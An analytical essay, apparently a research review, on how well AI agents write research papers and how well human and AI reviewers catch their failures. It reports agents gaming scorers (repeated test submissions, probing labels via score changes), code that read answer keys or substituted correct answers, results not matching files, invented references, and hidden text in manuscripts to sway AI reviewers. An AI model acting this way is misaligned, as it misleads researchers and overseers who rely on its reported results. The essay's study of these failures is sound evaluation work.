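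This preference could bias the results in either direction. A judge that favors typical AI prose may mark a paper down for changes that a human expert would welcome. It may also reward advice that makes a paper more polished but no more accurate. AutoResearchClaw's score rose from 4.03 to 7.27 for the whole paper, but only from 0.596 to 0.648 when reviewers also examined the code and output. This difference is large enough to make the second possibility a serious one.

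## Can reviewers, human or AI, catch these failures?

A reviewer who reads only the paper sees only what the agent chose to include. Many of the failures described so far leave no trace in the paper, so the chance of catching them depends heavily on what else the reviewer can examine.

| What the reviewer has | Failures that become visible | Failures that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Weak baselines, small samples, claims that contradict the paper's own figures | Code that tests something else |
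| The code | A memory the agent never uses, leaked test answers, results typed into the program | Runs that the agent left out |
| The run logs and result files | Misattributed numbers, unreported reruns, skipped experiments | Results due to chance |
| A new run of the same code | Reported results that the code does not produce | Faults in the design, which the new run repeats |
| A new run with more samples or changed conditions | Chance results, over-general conclusions | An unimportant question, or one that someone has already answered |

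### From the manuscript to a new run

In CodeScientist, code review and replication eliminated seven of the 13 findings that outside readers had passed. Access to logs and code raised the accuracy of the AI auditor tested by Luo and colleagues from chance level to 74 percent. The logs helped most with detecting poor benchmark choices, misused metrics and selective reporting, while the code helped reveal programs that did not match the described method.

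*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of review on 117 complete papers. Three coding agents each wrote 39 of the papers, in 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 per paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the papers from the manuscripts alone, and other AI reviewers then scored them with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected every paper and its files.

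| Agent | Score from the manuscript (of 10) | Change with code and logs | Papers with results that don't match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers as highly as human papers. It gave an average score of 5.59 to human papers that ICLR 2025 had accepted and 5.34 to those it had rejected. It also ranked Claude Code above Codex, although Claude Code's results failed to match its files six times as often as Codex's did. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

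The drop in scores is weaker evidence than the inspection, because the reviewers and their instructions changed along with the material they reviewed. Claude Code and Kimi Code also lost almost the same number of points despite very different rates of mismatch. Luo and colleagues' test better isolates the value of logs and code, since the auditor and the projects stayed the same.

Even when a new run produces the right number, reviewers may disagree about whether the result is valid. In *ReproBridge* (2026), agents repeated 1,029 tasks from machine-learning papers using the released code. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the published value in 838 of them. Two AI auditors then examined how it had obtained those matches. Codex ruled 51 of them invalid, while Claude ruled only four invalid.

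### Thirty-five laboratories of agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The experiment grew from one laboratory to 35, whose 936 agents wrote 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Human operators provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

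The agents shared a preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most of their experiments involved training or examining fairly small open language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

Some of the agents' habits were better than the earlier evidence suggests. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6 percent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. When agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. The ledger probably helped, because it is harder to misattribute a number linked to its source. But these audits show only that the numbers matched the files, which can happen even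 when the experiment was faulty.

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Two tests compared what its referees could do with text and what they could do with code:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Text-only referees read 16 drafts with a known flaw | They caught the flaw in 11 |
| Text-only referees read the 16 corrected versions | They repeated the objection to 10 |
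| An editor turned 156 major criticisms into code and ran it | 77 overturned the headline conclusion |
| The editor did the same with 120 minor criticisms | 24 overturned the headline conclusion |

The referees caught 11 flaws, but they also objected to 10 of the corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts had the flaw, an objection from these referees would raise the probability of a flaw only from 50 percent to 11 ÷ (11 + 10), or 52 percent. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A disclosed weakness may still be a good reason to criticize a paper, but it is not a sign that the paper misleads its readers.

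Running the criticisms as code gave much clearer answers. The referees' severity ratings were informative, since major criticisms overturned a conclusion 49 percent of the time and minor ones 20 percent. But an editor who treated every major criticism as fatal would have been wrong about half the time, and one who ignored the minor ones would have missed 24 serious problems.

The journal learned partly by accident that reading code can catch serious faults. When its referees ran out of credit and stopped, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew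 the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

The agents were much worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68 percent presented it as proof that no effect existed. A non-significant result rarely proves this. Suppose one method solves 70 of 100 problems and another solves 76 of a different 100. The difference is not significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +18 percentage points, so the second method could be much better. To show no important difference, a study needs an interval that excludes every difference that would matter.

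The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One agent got thousands of errors because of a limit on how often it could call a model, and plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

More reviews would not necessarily have caught these mistakes, because many of the agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. If each reviewer's score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, the average of *n* scores has an error variance of:

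σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Five reviewers with independent errors cut the variance to 20 percent of its original value. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers cut it only to 60 percent, and a thousand could not cut it below 50 percent.

### More rigorous but less novel?

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale, without the authors' names:

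| Quality | Agents' score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Matching claims to evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. This holds for the average scores, but the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

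Another reason for caution is that the judges read only the text, so a paper that describes its controls in detail may score well for rigor even if its code doesn't apply them. The same project found that all 21 text-only judge set-ups it tested failed a simple check with scrambled words.

A second comparison covered what human and agent papers contributed to continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90 percent contributed something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a way of measuring results. Only 20 percent of 125 agent studies did. 76 percent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11 percent of the agent studies. Most of the agents instead diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built.

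This comparison favors people, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and the agents' studies were not selected at all for it. Even so, the agents probably did lag behind. If the conferences accepted 30 percent of submissions and none of the rejected ones introduced anything new, 27 percent of all human submissions would have introduced something new. That is close to the agents' 20 percent, but it rests on an extreme assumption about the rejected papers. The result also fits the narrow range of ideas that earlier studies found. In controlled trials within the project, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early high scorer instead of exploring alternatives.

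### Why AI reviewers are easy to fool

The weaknesses of text-only review also affect papers written by humans. Research has found that wording alone can raise an AI reviewer's score and that different AI reviewers tend to make the same points. Ananya (2026) covered the problem for a general audience in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite 60 conference submissions without new experiments, at about 25 cents each. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or more emphatic wording, but some added interpretations that the results did not support. By comparison, the Stanford reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected human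 papers differed by only 0.25 points.

An honest author might use the same kind of rewrite to improve a paper's English, so a ban would be hard to enforce. Hiding text in a manuscript to influence AI reviewers is plainly dishonest, and *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) cites a report of 18 manuscripts with such text. The paper recommends letting reviewers click from each claim to the relevant code, log and output file, but warns that code files can also contain hidden instructions.

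Baumann and colleagues also studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detection tool had classified 21 percent of them as AI-generated. Average human scores predicted acceptance better than average AI scores. A randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 82 percent of the time with human scores and 71 percent with AI scores. The gap may be partly because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. In a separate simulation, AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15.

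AI reviewers can also disagree sharply about how strict to be. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of them, and another did so for all 200. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17 and 60.5 percent of the flaws. The models were often too harsh on published work and still missed deliberate errors. The study did not test human reviewers on the planted flaws, so it does not show that people would have caught more.

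LLM judgments of novelty are also unstable. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, reports in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that small changes in how researchers set up the evaluation can produce very different answers.

### Where AI feedback helps

Several studies nevertheless show that AI feedback can help both authors and reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI gave human reviewers private, optional feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. According to the summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27 percent of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and more informative. Because the trial was randomized, this is good evidence that the feedback improved the reviews, but longer reviews do not necessarily catch more errors in the papers.

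AAAI, another large AI conference, added one clearly labeled AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper, gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage for finding technical errors, but said they were more likely to contain errors and to exaggerate minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 49 percent said the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught, and only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

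AI review can help authors before they submit a paper. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) cites trials of a Google tool at two conferences, STOC and ICML, in which 92 percent of participants found the feedback helpful and 35 percent of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

Experts have also rated AI reviewers' individual criticisms highly. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated 60 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in the human reviews. However, the instructions limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms each, while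 the average human review contained nearly nine. The AI reviewers could therefore leave out weaker points, which may have raised their scores. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21 percent of their points, compared with 3 percent for pairs of people, so a second human reviewer adds more variety than a second AI reviewer.

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest case for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. Another AI model and former journal editors both rated the AI reviews higher on every criterion. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about one-third as often as the human reviews. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

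These results don't contradict the failures in the agents' journal, because they measure a different ability. A reviewer who tells every author to use a larger sample will often be right and will help many of them, but the advice does not distinguish sound papers from unsound ones. Authors can safely ignore a poor suggestion, but an editor who relies on a poor verdict may publish a false result or reject a good one.

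AI reviewers are more useful for verdicts when they can run experiments. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks a paper's claims by running the paper's code. In a study of 36 papers, human reviewers using the system found an average of 9.4 issues per paper, up from 5.6 when working alone, and spent 74 percent less time. The issue count is an imperfect measure, since one fatal flaw matters more than several small ones, but the system gives reviewers evidence to check instead of only an opinion.

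### Which checks still need a specialist?

Automation works best for checks whose answers someone can verify quickly. Software can confirm that a reference exists, that a program runs and that a reported number matches the right result file. Number matching still leaves many cases for people to resolve, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found with their number-tracing checker.

AI reviewers can also compare the code with the paper and propose tests, but someone needs to confirm the problems they report. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 warnings that an AI auditor had raised about code that passed scientists' tests. Some identified real differences between the code and its description, while others arose from contradictory instructions or from tests too weak to tell different outputs apart. Such warnings justify investigating a paper but not automatically rejecting it.

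Other checks can be only partly automated. A program can calculate whether a null result excludes an effect of a given size, but a specialist has to decide which effects are too small to matter. An AI can search for earlier work, but recognizing an old method under a new name takes knowledge of the field.

Specialists are hardest to replace in judging whether an experiment answers its question. For example, CodeScientist compared a goal-tracking agent with a random one. That comparison could pass every check of its code, numbers and replication and still provide no evidence about goal tracking.

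## When does a fully automated pipeline do as well?

Software struggles to judge whether an experiment answers its question, but in some research people can settle that once, before the work starts. If everyone agrees that a lower error on a fixed test is an improvement, a program can score every attempt, and nobody needs to know in advance which attempts are worth making. The case for full automation is strongest here, and it comes down to a ratio:

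cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of judging it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If an agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts, each success costs $2,000 when scoring is free. If a specialist had to spend $200 worth of time scoring each result, each success would cost $22,000.

### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project published by Anthropic, gave agents an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

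gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000.

People chose the problem, built the data sets, wrote the scoring program and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction. Without those directions, the agents settled on a few approaches and improved more slowly. In early trials, more detailed guidance made the agents do worse, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas prepared in advance, even though Claude had written the list. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people played. That undervalues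 the scoring program, without which the agents would have had nothing to improve.

The score of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed a single answer and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. But the best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, so its gains did not come only from exploiting the test. Another leading method brought no clear gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

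In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. They also collected 30 ideas for addressing seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed measurement errors, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

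Chen and colleagues' second comparison is more informative about human input. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The agents could drop the researcher's idea after a fair try, so the quality of that idea made little difference. The study did not test comments on how to measure a result, which is what CodeScientist's expert commented on most.

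### Training records and computer-checked proofs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. One track fixes the model and the data and counts training steps, so entrants can change little except the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best run needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

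The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also to enforce the rules or restart an agent. One restart led Claude to download a newly published human method, which it also used in its later record. When the instructions required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, the company cut off internet access and ran 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps. By then the best human claim was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days:

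share of the gap closed = (3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 82%

No model found a fundamentally new method, and most found similar ideas. The strong models tested their ideas better, repeating borderline experiments with new random starting points and retrying old failures after the rest of the recipe had changed. People had written the rules for a valid record, which required an average over eight fixed starting points and a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. People also chose which runs to continue after the first day.

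Mathematics has an even stricter scorer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how, in August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The attempt raised the share of these points proven to lie on the line from about 42 percent to more than 66 percent. The model generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for gaps before the proof was entered into Lean.

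In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Mathematicians had already developed a related approach for irregular forces, and the origin of the ideas in OpenAI's run is disputed. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim and decide whether it was worth proving.

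### Better than experts at choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured experimental judgment itself on eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The contestants, human or AI, only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent did the programming for all of them, so coding skill could not decide the outcome. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the field first, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They compared computing time at the lower of the two final scores:

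compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) across seven tasks, after refusing one other. At that average, it would typically match an expert's 40 hours of work in about 17 hours. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

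This result is hard to reconcile with the poor judgment agents showed in the shadow evaluations. A newer model explains only part of the difference, because Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best expert's score.

The tasks differ more than the models do. TasteVal supplies the question and returns a score after each completed submission, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to confirm the drop, and the experts in the baseline still had their scores. If the drop is real, losing the score roughly halves a model's efficiency but doesn't stop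 its progress. Even without the score, these agents knew what kind of result to look for, unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations.

The models also had the familiar weakness of rarely checking whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much identical runs varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On a scored task, a separate test set limits the damage from mistaking random variation for improvement. In an open-ended project, an agent that makes the same mistake can end up reporting a chance result in a paper.

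### What 166 automated papers achieved

FARS, built by the company Analemma, is an example of full automation where no program can score the result. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. People supplied nine broad topics at the start, and more than half of the papers went beyond them. The team published everything, including the failures.

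Volunteer reviewers then wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, with access to the code and logs. They used a 10-point scale on which 6 was the threshold for acceptance. They were instructed not to penalize short papers or well-tested negative results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean overall rating | 3.17 |
| Reviews giving a 6, the highest rating any paper received | 17.7% |
| Papers averaging 6 | 16 of 140 |
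| Papers averaging 6, among those with at least two reviews | 2 of 95 |
| Papers flagged for integrity problems | 39 of 140 |

Fourteen of the 16 successful papers had only one reviewer, so it is uncertain how many would pass a second review. At $1,120 per paper produced, each paper that reached the threshold cost about $9,800 by the generous count and $53,200 by the strict one, excluding any payment for reviewing. Two of the system's developers are among the named reviewers, which could have raised the scores, but the scores were still low.

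An AI reviewer rated the FARS papers more favorably. Zhang and colleagues submitted 102 of them to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave them 5.06 on average, only 0.28 points below human papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected. But this reviewer gives accepted and rejected human papers similar scores, while human reviewers' averages for the two groups were 1.52 points apart. Because the AI reviewer's scores are so compressed, 5.06 could mean a near miss or a clear failure. The volunteers' ratings suggest that most of the papers were clear failures, although their review form was different. The AI reviewer's scores also don't reflect the integrity problems that the volunteers flagged, because they are based only on the manuscript.

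*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a larger run with about 10,000 agents. One person sets budgets and writes calls for proposals, and the agents decide what to propose. Asked to improve the initial training of language models, several groups studied how to grow a large model out of a small trained one. An early group found a small gain but couldn't say whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Another group counted it and reported the same quality for about 30 percent less computing. The result depended on this choice, even though the agents had a number to improve. Other groups that tested the 30 percent claim did not all agree, and no outside expert has reviewed the work.

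### When does an expert comment pay for itself?

CodeScientist's figures allow a rough calculation of what human input is worth. Five runs at $4.23 cost $21.15 per idea, or about $1,058 for 50 ideas. Six findings therefore cost about $176 each with expert comments, and four cost about $264 each without them. If the comments caused the whole difference, the most that one could cost and still pay for itself would be:

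(6 ÷ 4 − 1) × $21.15 ≈ $10.60

That buys about five minutes of an expert's time at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used. A specialist could easily take longer to read the idea carefully and write a few sentences.

This leaves out the cost of checking the 19 findings that CodeScientist flagged in the run with comments. Jansen and colleagues do not report how many it flagged without comments. If that number was also 19, checking changes the answer considerably:

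| Expert time to check one flagged finding | Cost per finding without comments | Cost per finding with comments, before paying for them | Most a comment can cost | Expert time that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $264 | $176 | $10.60 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | $547 | $365 | $21.90 | 11 minutes |
| 2 hours | $1,395 | $930 | $55.80 | 28 minutes |
| 8 hours | $4,786 | $3,191 | $191.50 | 97 minutes |

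If checking each finding takes two hours, people's time makes up about 80 percent of the cost, and a half-hour comment nearly pays for itself. The second result depends on comments raising the share of flagged findings that are real. If the run without comments had flagged only about 13 findings, in proportion to its four successes, the limit would stay at $10.60 however long checking took.

The counts are very small, and if the difference of two findings was due to chance, comments would not be worth paying for. The prices date from 2025, and cheaper runs would lower the first row of the table but have little effect on the last. Larger projects make comments more worthwhile. A ten-minute comment would cost about $20, less than 2 percent of the price of a FARS paper, so it would pay for itself if it raised the yield from 2 percent to 2.04 percent.

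### Does faster AI research need open-ended judgment?

Agents could speed up AI research a great deal without ever writing a good open-ended paper, if enough of the work can be scored. Wen and colleagues question whether research taste matters when only results count, since an elegant idea may perform worse than a simple one and agents can try both. In their view, the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good tests. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that most scientific progress is incremental anyway.

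TasteVal supports this position. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found only components that were already in the published literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions. In a few days of work, the experts also got their results by tuning, combining and modifying known methods.

Scored research can also work on large models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version's score on an automated behavior audit rose to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The 65 percent is probably somewhat inflated, because the same audit had guided the agent's search.

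Kirgis and colleagues take the opposing view that an agent cannot learn from repeated scoring which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question or when to start over. The successes above support their point, because people had done that part of the work before the agents began. A flawed score also becomes more dangerous as agents make more attempts, because they are more likely to find the flaws. On this view, agents will use up the easy gains on each measure and then make little progress until people think of a better one. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves warn that progress may slow if it comes to require new ideas. They found that the models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

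The forecasts are sensitive to this disagreement. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgment alone would drive runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgment improves as fast in frontier research as on small tasks with quick, reliable scores, which the other side doubts.

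Both sides could accept that agents already do well when a trustworthy score exists. They disagree about how much of AI research can be scored that way, and about whether people or agents will build new scores. The second question matters more as agents improve, because faster search makes each score stop being useful sooner. If only people can replace the scores, human judgment will limit how fast research moves, even when agents run every experiment.

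There is a little evidence that agents can do some of this work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores, Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 5.0 both built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. It still had to guess at a measure someone else had chosen, which is easier than deciding what to measure.
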